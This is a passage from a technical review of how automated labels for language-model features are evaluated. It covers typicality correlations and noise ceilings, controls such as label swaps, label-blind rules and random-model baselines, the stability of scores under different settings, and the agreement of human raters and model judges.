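Human ratings are noisy, so even a feature that perfectly followed people's shared sense of typicality would not correlate perfectly with them. To measure the noise, the researcher splits the raters at random into two halves, averages the ratings in each half, and correlates the two sets of averages across the items. This is the split-half correlation. Suppose it is 0.80. Each half contains only ten of the 20 raters, so the full average must be more reliable than this. The Spearman–Brown formula makes the adjustment:

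reliability = 2r / (1 + r) = 1.6 / 1.8 = 0.89

A reliability of 0.89 means that average ratings from a second group of 20 raters would correlate with the first group's at about 0.89. Both groups' averages contain noise, but a perfect feature would not, so it could correlate more strongly with the first group's averages than the second group's do. Its expected correlation is the square root of the reliability, √0.89 ≈ 0.94. The researcher should therefore treat 0.94 rather than 1 as the ceiling when judging a feature's correlation.

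Another 20 raters would raise the reliability to 0.94 and the ceiling to 0.97, which is hardly worth the cost. Noise in the activations may be a bigger problem. The researcher can measure it the same way, by splitting the neutral sentences in half. If the average activations from the two halves correlate at only 0.60, the reliability of the average over all the sentences is 0.75, and the ceiling for the whole test falls to √(0.89 × 0.75) = 0.82. Adding sentences would then help more than adding raters. These formulas assume Pearson correlations and are only approximate for rank correlations.

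Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing Interpretable Object Representations from Human Behavior*, show how much the interpretation of a model's accuracy can depend on the ceiling, the highest accuracy any model could reach. They showed people photographs of three objects, asked them to choose the odd one out, and built a model that predicted 63.7% of the choices correctly. The ceiling was 67.3%, because people disagreed and the most popular answer accounted for only that share of choices on average. Guessing would be right a third of the time, so the model covered about 89% of the distance from guessing to the ceiling.

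Two halves of an American sample can agree closely because they share the same local examples, so close agreement doesn't show that the ratings hold in other countries. In *Cross-Language Typicality Effects in a Multilingual Large Language Model*, Gupta, Haarer and colleagues (2025) compared norms from five countries in eight categories, measuring an item's typicality by the share of people who named it. The median correlation between countries was 0.79 for sports and 0.77 for vehicles, but 0.15 for vegetables and −0.11 for professions. A label about vegetables may therefore need raters from more than one country, or the researcher may need to decide which country's vegetables it refers to.

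### Typicality ratings from a language model

A language model could replace the 20 raters at almost no cost. Gupta and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini. Their prompt explained typicality and asked the model to rate each item from 1 to 10 as a 35-year-old living in the relevant country. They averaged ten ratings per item. The average correlation with the human norms was 0.74 in French, 0.69 in English, 0.46 in German, 0.44 in Spanish and 0.17 in Portuguese.

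The Portuguese result is probably weak evidence about the model, because those norms came from children aged 3 to 12. The other results are encouraging, particularly since the norms record how many people named an item, which is only a rough substitute for a typicality rating. But the results varied a lot by category, from good for animals to generally poor for professions, vegetables and vehicles.

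Model ratings seem good enough for a first pass over many features, with human raters for the features that matter. However, repeated runs of one model are not independent, as with GPT-3's property lists, so a split-half calculation on them would produce a ceiling close to 1 even if the ratings were wrong. The ratings and the feature's activations may also both depend on how common a word is in text, which would look like agreement about typicality.

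### The objection from odd numbers

A serious objection to this test is that people give graded typicality ratings even for categories with exact definitions. In *What some concepts might not be* (Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman, 1983), participants rated 3 as a better odd number than 447, even though they knew that every whole number is either odd or not. Graded ratings for "bird" or "furniture" therefore don't show that membership in those categories is a matter of degree.

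The same reasoning applies to activations. Suppose a feature labeled "odd numbers" fires more strongly on 3 than on 447, in line with the ratings. This would not show that the feature represents how odd a number is, because small numbers are also shorter and more common in text, and either fact could explain both the ratings and the activations.

A low correlation is equally hard to interpret. A feature might have an activation of 5 on every odd number and zero on everything else. The label "odd numbers" would be accurate, but the correlation between activation and typicality among odd numbers would be undefined because the activation never changes. In practice the activations would vary slightly, say between 4.98 and 5.02, and Spearman's formula would rank these tiny differences as if they were large, so the correlation could take almost any value. Before computing a correlation, the researcher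 should check whether the activations vary enough to be worth ranking, for instance by comparing the average for the most typical third of the items with the average for the least typical third.

McCloskey and Glucksberg partly answer the objection. Their participants disagreed about membership as well as typicality, so the boundary of a category such as furniture does seem vague. But this answers the objection only for items near the boundary. Nobody doubts that a penguin is a bird, even though it is an atypical one. A researcher who has judgments of both membership and typicality can test which one the feature follows by repeating the correlation on only the items that every judge accepted as members. If the gradient disappears, it probably reflected doubts about membership. If it remains, the feature distinguishes better and worse examples among undisputed members.

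Armstrong and colleagues also discuss the idea that a concept has a core, which determines what belongs, and a set of cues that people use to recognize examples quickly. For "grandmother", the core is being the mother of a parent, and the cues might include gray hair. A feature could respond to the cues while other parts of the model represent the core. Its activations would match the typicality ratings closely, but it would miss a 40-year-old grandmother and fire on elderly women without children. Testing near-misses would reveal this problem, which a typicality test alone would not detect.

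The objection seems right, so the test can check a claim about strength but not whether a label is true. The test is most useful when someone relies on the strongest activations, as an explainer does when it writes a label from them.

The individual items are more informative than the correlation between activation and human typicality ratings. If "chicken", "turkey" and "duck" rank far higher by activation than by human rating, the feature may respond to poultry as food and only weakly to other birds. The researcher can test this with sentences about beef and pork, which would be unlikely to appear in a list of near-misses for "birds".

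### What studies of representations have found

Most evidence so far concerns whole representations, meaning all the numbers or features that describe a word, so it gives only a rough idea of what to expect from one feature.

The most favorable case comes from people rather than language models. Zheng, Baker and colleagues used about 1.45 million odd-one-out choices to describe 1,854 objects with 49 dimensions. Each object has a value of zero or more on each dimension, and a typical object is above zero on 14 of them. The similarity of two objects is the sum of the products of their values:

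S(i,j) = Σ x(i,f) · x(j,f)

In the model, the probability that people group two of the three objects together is proportional to the exponential of their similarity. Fitting the model to the choices produces unnamed dimensions, much as training an SAE produces unnamed features. To interpret them, the team predicted each dimension from the properties in the CSLB norms, with a median correlation of 0.58. One dimension was about animals, and others were about being metal, wooden, or red.

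They then tested typicality in the nine categories with at least 25 objects. For each category, they averaged the values of its members and measured how similar each member was to that average. The median correlation with typicality norms was 0.55. It was highest for weapons (0.69), vehicles (0.67) and clothing (0.66), and lowest for tools (0.34) and animals (−0.14). Similarity to the average animal didn't predict which animals people consider typical, even though the data yielded a clear animal dimension. Since these dimensions come from human judgments, a correlation of around 0.5 would be a good result for a feature inside a language model.

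Language models have generally done worse. Shani and colleagues combined Rosch's ratings with those of McCloskey and Glucksberg, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories, and tested more than 40 models. They measured the cosine similarity between the model's representations of an item, such as "robin", and its category name, "bird". In the models' input layers, the correlation with typicality was 0.38 for BERT, an older model that reads text without generating it, and below 0.15 for most models that generate text. The same representations were much better for sorting the items into categories. The layers that were best for sorting had even weaker correlations with typicality than the input layers.

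The ratings that Gupta and colleagues obtained from GPT-4o-mini suggest that some models have a fair amount of information about typicality. Similarity to the category name may simply be a poor way to find it, so Shani and colleagues may go too far when they conclude that language models miss much of the inner structure of human categories.

Bolik and colleagues repeated the test with SAE features. They recorded which features were active on each item and on the category name, and measured the overlap between the two sets as intersection over union. Their main results come from the smallest Gemma 3 model (270 million parameters), though they also tested models with up to 27 billion. For most categories, the correlation between this overlap and human typicality was close to zero. The overlap matched the model's own similarity structure more closely than it matched human judgments.

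This result doesn't show that SAE labels are wrong, because overlap between sets of features doesn't test the label of any one feature. Suppose 50 features are active on each of the words "bird", "robin" and "penguin". "Robin" shares 20 of its features with "bird", for an overlap of 20/80 = 0.25, and "penguin" shares 15, for an overlap of 15/85 = 0.18. Now suppose one of the shared features is a perfect bird feature, with an activation of 9 on "robin" and 3 on "penguin". Overlap ignores activation strength, so this feature adds one to the shared count for both words. The difference between 0.25 and 0.18 comes entirely from other features, which may concern spelling, grammar or cold climates. Overlap could therefore be unrelated to typicality even if the bird feature's activation tracked it exactly, and it could track typicality even if the bird feature's activation didn't.

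Choosing the relevant units first seems to make a large difference to how well activations match human judgments. *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2025) tested how well each neuron's activation separates sentences about a concept, such as "cat", from other sentences. It kept the neurons that did this well and measured how many of them two concepts share. Across 1,000 pairs of words, this overlap correlated with human similarity judgments at 0.70 in the smallest of three Pythia models and 0.79 in the largest. People agreed with one another at 0.84, while the similarity of the models' word embeddings reached only 0.25. The published version, *ExpertLens* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026), reports that the selected neurons match the level of agreement between people and do significantly better than SAE features.

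These figures are not comparable with the typicality results, because the task is easier. When a list contains both related and unrelated words, a method gets credit for telling them apart. Including non-members inflated the correlation for the bird feature in the same way. A typicality test requires putting robins, ducks and penguins in the right order. Still, the method could supply good candidates for such a test. In the largest model, 42% of the neurons selected for all four of "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah" were also selected for "animal".

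None of these studies compares human typicality ratings with the activations of a single feature. Pichat, Campoli and colleagues (2024), in *Neuropsychology of AI*, come closest. They studied 12,800 neurons from the first two layers of GPT-2 XL, and for each neuron took the 100 tokens with the highest average activation. They treated a token's average activation as its degree of membership in the neuron's category, and compared it with the similarity between the tokens' embeddings. But nobody rated the tokens, so both quantities come from the model, and the odd-number example calls into question whether activation measures degree of membership. A direct test would take fairly little work for features labeled with everyday categories such as birds, fruit or furniture, because human typicality ratings for them are already public.

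## Checking that the score depends on the label

A high score supports a label only if a wrong label would have scored lower. A wrong label might score just as high, because the judge also reads the test items, which can contain clues to the right answer. Four controls check how much of a score depends on the label and how much we can infer from that score about the feature. Most can reuse existing test items.

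### Swapping in another feature's label

The simplest control is to keep a feature's test items, replace its label with one from another feature, and score again. The judge should do no better than guessing. The labels in Huang and colleagues' audit passed this check and had an average F1 of zero on randomly chosen neurons.

The swap also shows the score that guessing gets on a given test. On *SAEBench*, for instance, it would probably reveal the high baseline of about 0.71.

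Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, ran the control on simulation scores for 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons that GPT-4 had labeled. The judge was Jev, a commercial model that picks from a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. The average score was 0.197 with the real labels and 0.017 with labels from other neurons, so the scores were low but depended almost entirely on the label.

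That isn't true of every judge. Chen also trained a small text model to predict which tokens activate a feature, using short texts from Neuronpedia. On 100 features held back from training, it scored 0.526 with the real labels and about 0.16 with other features' labels, so even a completely wrong label can get a clearly positive score. A version trained without any labels scored much higher than that, at 0.438, presumably because a wrong label leads the model to predict the wrong tokens, while a model without a label can still use other clues. A large drop after swapping labels can therefore exaggerate how much the real label contributed.

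The replacement label must also differ from the original. In McCann's collection of 722 features, a random swap would have a 14% chance of giving a feature labeled "plural nouns" the same label.

### Rules that never read the label

A more direct control is to try to get the answers right without the label. Chen wrote rules that use neither the label nor the words of the text, only facts about how the software built each item, such as which tokens it marked. He applied them to 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, in which a language model had judged whether the marked tokens fit the label. The runs cover 500 random features of a GPT-2 Small SAE. A rule that only counts the marks reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language-model judges.

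Counting works because the software marks activating and non-activating texts differently. In an activating text, it marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest in that text. A non-activating text has no such tokens, so the software marks random ones. It marks as many as the average number of tokens with activation above zero in the activating texts, rounded up. More tokens are above zero than above the 30% threshold, so non-activating texts usually get more marks than activating ones.

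Suppose a feature typically has activations of 10, 2 and 1 on three neighbouring tokens. Only the first gets a mark, because the other two are below 3, but every non-activating text gets three marks. Anyone who knew this could get a perfect score by counting marks. In the stored runs, non-activating texts had 3.6 marks on average and activating texts had 1.9.

The positions of the marks also reveal which texts are activating. Each stored text is a window of 17 tokens centred on the feature's strongest activation, so the peak is on the ninth token in 91.3% of the activating texts. The software resets its random number generator before marking each non-activating text, so the marks fall in the same places every time, and these rarely include the ninth token.

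| Who or what answers | Basis for answering "yes" | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model judges | The marked tokens seem to fit the label | 0.838 |
| Count rule | The number of marks differs from the number on non-activating texts | 0.969 |
| Ninth-token rule | The ninth token has a mark | 0.979 |
| Largest-count rule | The text has fewer marks than the most heavily marked text in the run | 0.905 |
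| Single-span rule | The marks form one unbroken stretch | 0.924 |

The count rule has an unfair advantage because it is given the number of marks in the non-activating texts. The last two rules in the table don't need that number. Chen found them after looking at the data, then tested them unchanged on 500 other features, where they scored 0.902 and 0.913 against 0.844 for the judges. On 27 runs for a Gemma model, the count rule also beat the judges easily, but these two rules did not clearly beat them.

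None of this shows that the judges used these clues. To find out, Chen gave each non-activating text the same pattern of marks as an activating one. The scores of the count and ninth-token rules fell to about 0.5, as they should, but the score of Llama 3.1 70B changed by only 0.001, so it evidently wasn't relying on the marks. Gemini 2.0 Flash may have been, since in the stored runs it accepted activating texts 24 percentage points less often when the ninth token had no mark, compared with 4 points for Llama. Texts with an off-centre peak may be harder to judge, but that would probably have affected both models.

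Matching the marks leaves at least one other possible clue. The judge reads five texts at a time, and if the same word is marked in three of them, it could guess that those three activate the feature without using the label. Running the same items with another feature's label would test for this.

Hand-built tests can have the same fault. In the invented test of "verse numbers", 80 texts contained a marked item and the 120 random texts did not. The feature fired on 46 of the marked texts and none of the random ones. Simply predicting that the feature fires on every marked text would give a balanced accuracy of 0.89, slightly better than the 0.88 of the label "verse numbers". Marking a random phrase in each of the random texts would fix this.

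### Simulation on ordinary text

The 17-token windows also make simulation too easy. A rule that ignores the label and predicts activation only on the ninth token has an average correlation of 0.732 with the real activations. Jev, which reads the labels, scored 0.478 on the same kind of text.

To remove this clue, Chen cut windows of 64 tokens from ordinary web text, placing the activating token at a random position. Each of 49 features got about five windows in which it fires and five random ones. Predicting the centre token now scored 0.003. Jev scored 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with labels from other features, and did better with the real label for 46 of the 49 features. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, scored 0.194 with the real labels and 0.019 with labels from other features. This is good evidence that a simulation score can depend on the label.

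A follow-up experiment suggests that the drop from 0.478 to 0.331 came from the length of the windows rather than the missing clue. Jev scored 0.084 higher on windows of 17 tokens than on windows of 64, while centring the peak made almost no difference.

The mixture of activating and random texts leaves one more shortcut, because a judge can earn a positive correlation by recognizing which texts activate the feature without finding the right tokens. Chen separates the two contributions:

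r = r_w · √(1 − η²) · √(1 − η̂²) + r_b · η · η̂

Here r_w is the correlation within texts, after subtracting each text's average, and r_b is the correlation between the texts' averages. η² is the share of the variation in real activations that lies between texts, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. Of Jev's 0.331, the first term contributes 0.285 and the second 0.045, so most of the score comes from finding the right tokens.

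The OpenAI test sets for GPT-2 XL look worse. A prediction that gives every token its text's true average activation scores 0.288 on them, while GPT-4 scored 0.160 using the labels. No judge could make that prediction, since it uses the real activations, but it shows how high a score can get from picking the right texts alone. A label that correctly names the topic of those texts deserves some credit for that. Reporting the within-text term separately would show whether the label also helps predict differences between tokens in the same text.

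### Whether published rankings are wrong

Chen says that these results concern the level of a score and do not show that published orderings of features or SAEs are wrong. When Jev scored 49 features on both the stored texts and the ordinary web text, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.732. A test specified in advance found no evidence that the position clue changed the order.

This is only mildly reassuring, because nobody knows how sensitive the test is. The test also found nothing when Chen planted a clue in the data, but that clue had hardly changed the ranking, so there was little to detect.

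He also checked one published comparison, in which the larger of two SAEs for Gemma 2 9B scored 0.03 higher on fuzzing. The count rule gives the smaller SAE a score 0.028 higher, so a judge that followed the marks would have narrowed the gap. Removing the clue changed the gap measured with Llama by only 0.004.

His main recommendation is to report each score alongside the score of the best rule that ignores the label. For example, a fuzzing score of 0.84 means little if a rule that only counts marks scores 0.97 on the same items.

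### Features from a random model

A label can pass both controls and still describe something the model never learned. To test for this, researchers score features from a model with random weights.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with randomized weights. They then had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 features per SAE and judge the labels by fuzzing. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped.

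Scores were close to chance only in a further control, which replaced the numbers that represent each token with fresh noise every time the token appeared. In this version, nothing links one "March" to the next. An ordinary random model keeps that link, because it always starts from the same numbers for "March". Its layers scramble those numbers, but they do so consistently. If W is a table of random weights and x is a sum of patterns, then

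W(f₁·d₁ + f₂·d₂) = f₁·(W·d₁) + f₂·(W·d₂)

The patterns change but the activations f₁ and f₂ don't, so an SAE can still find a feature that fires on "March". Real layers also contain steps that don't follow this equation, but Heap and colleagues show with small artificial examples that these steps can also preserve much of the structure.

The label "the word 'March'" would be true of such a feature, so a high-scoring label can still be true. But the result shows that a high average score is poor evidence that the features reflect anything learned in training. Heap and colleagues say their results don't imply that SAEs fail on trained models.

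The similarity may be less general than it first appears. The gap between trained and random models was wider in the smaller Pythia models, and Bricken and colleagues had found that automated scores distinguished trained from random single-layer models. In an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one participant reports that Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers considered the results valid but partly due to the labeling pipeline. This account is second-hand but plausible, because a feature that fires on one word is about the easiest kind to label and score.

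Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens. A feature that fires only on "March" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rises in later layers of trained models but tends to stay low in random ones, a difference the scores did not show. Comparing trained and random features with similar entropy would be fairer, because single-token features would then not dominate both averages.

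### Features with random directions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model, Gemma 2 2B, and trained SAEs on it in which either the encoder or the decoder stayed random or close to random. The encoder determines when each feature fires, and the decoder contains the pattern that each feature adds to the sum.

The paper's best-known result compares an ordinary SAE with one whose decoder patterns each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points. GPT-4o-mini labeled 200 features from each SAE and then judged 50 activating and 50 random texts per feature. Its average accuracy was 0.90 for the ordinary SAE and 0.87 or 0.88 (the paper gives both) for the restricted one, from a single training run.

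The restricted patterns get nearly the same scores, but they are not necessarily close to random, because a cosine of 0.8 with their starting directions still lets them learn a good deal. A pattern that starts at a right angle to some meaningful direction can move until its cosine with that direction is 0.6. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 numbers per token, typically have a cosine of only about 0.02.

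Korznikov and colleagues reasonably answer that ordinary SAEs don't move far at first either. After 10% of training, one had nearly reached its final reconstruction quality, while its patterns still had cosine similarities of around 0.8 with their starting points. But this may only mean that ordinary SAEs also learn a lot from modest changes in direction.

A bigger problem is that the restricted SAE still had a fully trained encoder. Most labels describe when a feature fires, so a control with a random encoder is more relevant. Only about 30% of the features in that control scored above 0.7, while the ordinary SAE's features averaged 0.90. Because some random features score this well, a score just above 0.7 is weak evidence that the SAE learned anything from training.

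The scores were also close on tests other than labeling. Detecting a concept with a single feature worked 72% of the time with the ordinary SAE and 69% with the best random version. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". That seems right, although the evidence on labels in particular is weaker than the headline figures suggest.

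### How far the settings move a score

Small gaps between SAEs are hard to interpret because the scores also depend on choices that have nothing to do with the features. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch et al., 2026) varied four of these choices for SAEs on two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. For every score tested, the four choices together accounted for more of the variation than the type of SAE did. For simulation scores on Pythia, the random draw of activating examples alone accounted for 59% of the variation, and the type of SAE for less than 7%.

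They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

An ICC of 1 means each feature keeps its score when a setting changes, and an ICC near 0 means differences between features are mostly noise. The table lists the values for Pythia first and Apertus second.

| What changes | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
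|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of activating examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Body of text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Explainer model | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

The first row is the most worrying, since a new draw from the same texts should change scores very little. The ten features with the highest simulation or detection scores on one draw overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as two random selections would, so a paper that displays its ten best-scoring features may be showing a nearly random ten. Switching to a different body of text could change scores for a legitimate reason, since a feature for computer code may behave differently on Wikipedia. But scores were also unstable between two similar collections of general web text.

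van der Ben and colleagues conclude that fuzzing is unreliable throughout and that detection is the most stable score. Fuzzing does seem too sensitive to the wording of the label, though it held up better than the others to a new draw. A low ICC can also arise because the features barely differ. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 and the noise has one of 0.10, the ICC is 0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.01) = 0.2, even though each score is usually within 0.1 of the truth.

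Average scores vary much less than individual scores. The mean detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four bodies of text. That spread of 0.033 is still at least as large as the gap Korznikov and colleagues found between ordinary and nearly random features, although they used a somewhat different score.

For a single label, repeating the test can make the score more reliable. If the draws are independent, averaging a detection score over 14 of them would raise its reliability from 0.18 to about 0.75. The real label and any control should also use the same items on each draw, so that a lucky set of texts helps both equally. A stable score can still be invalid because, as Chen points out, a clue that is present under every setting adds no variation, so this kind of study can't detect it.

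### Separating a feature from similar ones

A label could pass all the controls so far and still fit a hundred other features equally well. In McCann's collection, for instance, 101 features share the label "plural nouns". McCann calls this descriptive collision, and argues that the usual scores can't detect it because they test a label against one feature at a time.

The size of the problem is uncertain. The features come from a study of circuits in two models, and the most common labels are nearly all about grammatical number or gender, such as "plural animate nouns", "singular subjects" and "promotes singular verbs". A collection gathered largely for a few grammatical tasks will repeat grammatical labels. A random sample of features would probably repeat them less, at least if the same experts wrote the labels. The paper's counts also don't add up, since 470 features from one model and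 277 from the other, less one duplicate, make 746, not 722.

The features are also spread over many parts of the models. The 101 features labeled "plural nouns" come from 18 locations, but that still averages between five and six per location. Of the 106 labels used more than once, 60 appear in at least two layers. Repetition across layers may be harmless because a model can carry the same information from one layer to the next, and McCann accepts that some of these features may be deliberate copies.

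A repeated label can be correct, since two features in different layers could both fire on every plural noun and on nothing else. But if two features with the same label fire on different texts, the label can't have perfect precision and recall for both. In some of their notes, the experts describe some of the "plural nouns" features as active in "algebra contexts" or "scientific contexts", which suggests that the short label is too broad for those features. In such cases, the repeated label is a sign of an ordinary error that random test texts are unlikely to reveal.

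McCann proposes a discrimination score to measure how well a label separates its feature from similar ones. It works as follows.

1. Run the model over a collection of texts and record which features fire on each.
2. Find the k features that fire on the most similar set of texts. The measure is Jaccard similarity, another name for intersection over union.
3. For each of these neighbours, draw m pairs of texts. In each pair, one text activates only the feature under test and the other activates only the neighbour.
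4. Give the judge the label and have it estimate, for each text, the probability that the feature fires.
5. Count the share of pairs in which the text that really activates the feature gets the higher probability, and average the shares over the neighbours.

A score of 1 means the judge always picks the right text using the label, and 0.5 means the label doesn't help. Suppose a feature fires on years but has the label "dates". One neighbour fires on days of the month and another on page numbers, and the researcher draws four pairs of texts for each. "The war ended in 1945" and "the shop closes on the 4th" both mention dates, so the judge can only guess, and gets two of the four pairs right. The judge easily separates years from page numbers and gets all four right. The discrimination score is (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75. Changing the label to "years" should bring the score close to 1. Listing the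 result for each neighbour is useful because the average doesn't show that the label is no help against one of them.

McCann reports no results for this score, so nobody has shown that it works in practice. The formula counts a tie as a failure, so a judge that gave both texts the same probability every time would score 0 instead of 0.5. Counting each tie as half a success would fix this. It seems better to take neighbours from the same SAE, because a correct label will score lower if the neighbours come from other layers where the model has copied the feature. The score can't compare two features that always fire together, since no text activates only one of them.

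With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, the judge reads 64 texts. McCann estimates that this takes about 32 times as much judging as a detection score, but he seems to count a detection score as a single query. Paulo and colleagues typically use 200 texts for theirs, so the difference should be much smaller. With only 32 pairs, the result is imprecise, because a label that doesn't help the judge could easily score anywhere from 0.33 to 0.67 by chance.

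Another correction, which takes less computation, divides a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would become 0.95 / 101, or about 0.009. This seems far too harsh on a label that may be right about most of what its feature does. It is also easy to exploit, because adding a different number to the end of each label would restore the full score without adding information about the features.

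## How far to trust human raters and language-model judges

Every test described so far needs a judge to decide whether a label covers an input. The judge may be a crowdworker, a graduate student, the researcher or, most often, a language model. Careless judging lowers the scores of good labels, and a wrong label can score well if the judge shares the explainer's misunderstandings.

### Three tasks for human raters

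In the most common task, raters see a label next to the inputs that activate the feature most strongly and rate how well the label fits those inputs. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that this measures only recall and ignores weaker activations. For example, the label "animals" would get a perfect score for a feature that activates only on dogs.

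A harder task is to read the label and choose which of two texts activates the feature. A label can fail by covering the wrong text, but to pass it only has to fit the right text better than the wrong one. As in the earlier tests, a label that is too broad will fail only if the wrong text is a near-miss.

Chang and colleagues introduced the intruder task in 2009 to test topic models, which group words that tend to occur in the same documents. Participants looked for the word that didn't belong, such as "tractor" among "violin", "flute", "cello" and "harp". Paulo and Belrose adapted the task to features by mixing four texts that activate a feature with one that doesn't. Their raters never see a label, so the task measures whether the feature's examples have something recognizable in common. A high score suggests that a good label exists, but the feature's current label could still be wrong.

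*SAEExplainer* uses the two-text task in its human test. The wrong answers are fairly demanding because they resemble the activating text in meaning but leave the feature at zero. Three annotators each judged 50 features. They averaged 43.67 correct answers with SAEExplainer's labels, 40.67 with Claude's, 37.33 with GPT's and 31.00 with Neuronpedia's default labels. Guessing would give 25. If annotators either know the answer or guess, the share they know is 2 × 43.67/50 − 1 = 75% for SAEExplainer and 24% for the default labels. That difference is convincing, but the gap of three correct answers between SAEExplainer and Claude could easily be chance. The activating texts were all strong examples, so the test provides little evidence about weak activations.

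### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters can agree often simply because both accept nearly everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters judge 100 items, and each accepts 90.

| | Rater B accepts | Rater B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A accepts | 85 | 5 |
| Rater A rejects | 5 | 5 |

Raters A and B agree on 90% of the items, and each accepts 90% of them. If their answers were unrelated, both would accept 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the items and both would reject 1%, so they would agree on 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. The table shows that B accepted half of the items that A rejected, which the 90% agreement does not show. If each rater had accepted half of the items, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

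Kappa can also be low for accurate raters when the label applies to few items. If two raters each make random mistakes on 5% of items, their kappa is 0.81 when the label applies to half of the items, but only 0.25 when it applies to 2%. Kappas are therefore comparable only between tests with a similar mix of items.

A high kappa shows agreement only on the question the raters answered. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) examines which kinds of feature best predict human brain activity. GPT-4 classified the features as semantic, syntactic, lexical, prediction-related or other. Two graduate students in computational linguistics who were not authors of the paper then checked 500 features per layer, 100 from each category. Kappa was 0.81 overall but only 0.58 for "other". The students moved 11% of the features GPT-4 had classified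 as semantic to another category.

This supports the sorting well, but it doesn't validate individual labels, because a feature that fires on "dog" is semantic whether its label is "dogs" or "animals". It's also unclear how many features were checked. Each annotator worked about 40 hours, which would leave about 14 seconds per feature if they checked 500 features in each of roughly 20 layers. An appendix mentions only 500 features, without "per layer", which fits the hours better.

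### What a crowdsourcing study found

*Beyond Top Activations* (2026) is the final version of a study by Oikarinen and his co-authors. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, see a label and 15 images and select the images that the label describes. They don't see the neuron's activations, so they decide only what the label covers. The researchers then correlate the workers' answers with the activations.

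The neurons come from two image models, but the method could be adapted to text. The main obstacle is cost. Collecting three ratings for each of the 50,000 images in the dataset would cost about $600 per label. A small random sample is cheap but will usually miss a rare concept, as in the "2000 and 2001" example.

The ideal is to draw each image with a probability proportional to |a · c|. Here a is the neuron's activation and c is whether the image shows the concept, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. Nobody knows c before the workers answer, so the team estimates it with SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. They mix in some random draws in case SigLIP is wrong:

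q(x) = 0.8 · q_SigLIP(x) + 0.2 / N

Here q(x) is the chance of drawing image x, and N is the number of images. Each answer gets the weight (1/N) / q(x), which corrects for the oversampling, as the weights for verses and clock times did. The random draws keep every weight at 5 or below. Oikarinen and colleagues report that this selection reaches the same accuracy with about 1/13 as many images.

The advantage over random sampling depends on how well SigLIP recognizes the concept. In a simulation with 180 images per neuron, the estimated correlation was off by 9% on average for concepts that SigLIP detected almost perfectly, compared with 68% for random sampling. For concepts on which SigLIP did little better than guessing, both methods were off by about 27%.

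The workers also made many mistakes. In a validation test with ten neurons, 600 images per neuron and nine raters per image, they disagreed with the dataset's own labels about 23% of the time, even though the study accepted only workers with more than 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%. The 2025 version of the study estimated the error at 13%, using five neurons with clear concepts such as "lizard", so the rate probably depends a lot on the labels.

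The team combines the ratings using Bayes' rule, which, unlike a majority vote, takes into account how rare the concept is. It starts from the prior odds that the concept is present, multiplies them by 0.77/0.23 = 3.35 for each "yes", and divides them by the same number for each "no". If the prior probability is 5%, the odds are 1 to 19. Two yeses and a no change the odds to 3.35/19 = 0.18, a probability of 15%, whereas a majority vote would count the concept as present. Three yeses would raise the probability to 66%.

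The prior can also come from SigLIP's estimate for each image. If that estimate is 60%, two yeses and a no raise it to 83%. Pooling ratings this way needs about a third as many ratings. Together with the choice of images, it reduced the cost of evaluating 1,000 labels from about $90,000 to $2,160, with 180 images per label and three ratings per image. The estimated correlations are still rough. In the validation test, the expected error for an evaluation of this size was about 20% with SigLIP's prior and 25% with a fixed prior.

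Agreement among the workers was poor. *Beyond Top Activations* measures it with Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. Kappa was 0.40 in the validation test, and 0.27 and 0.19 for the two models in the main study. Three of the paper's authors also rated 150 images for each of the ten validation neurons, and their kappa was 0.77.

These figures also cast some doubt on the pooling formula, which assumes that every rater is equally likely to err on every image. If errors were independent and occurred at a rate of 23%, kappa could not exceed (1 − 2 × 0.23)² = 0.29. The observed kappa was 0.40, so the errors are not independent. Several workers may misread the same ambiguous image, for example, and collecting more votes won't correct a mistake that most people make. But the results were slightly worse when the team gave each image its own error rate, so the simple formula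 is a reasonable choice for now.

### When a model can stand in for people

Paulo and Belrose gave people and models the same intruder questions about 105 features of a small language model. The human raters, the authors themselves, found the intruder 64% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They found it 78% of the time when the four matching texts came from the top of the activation range.

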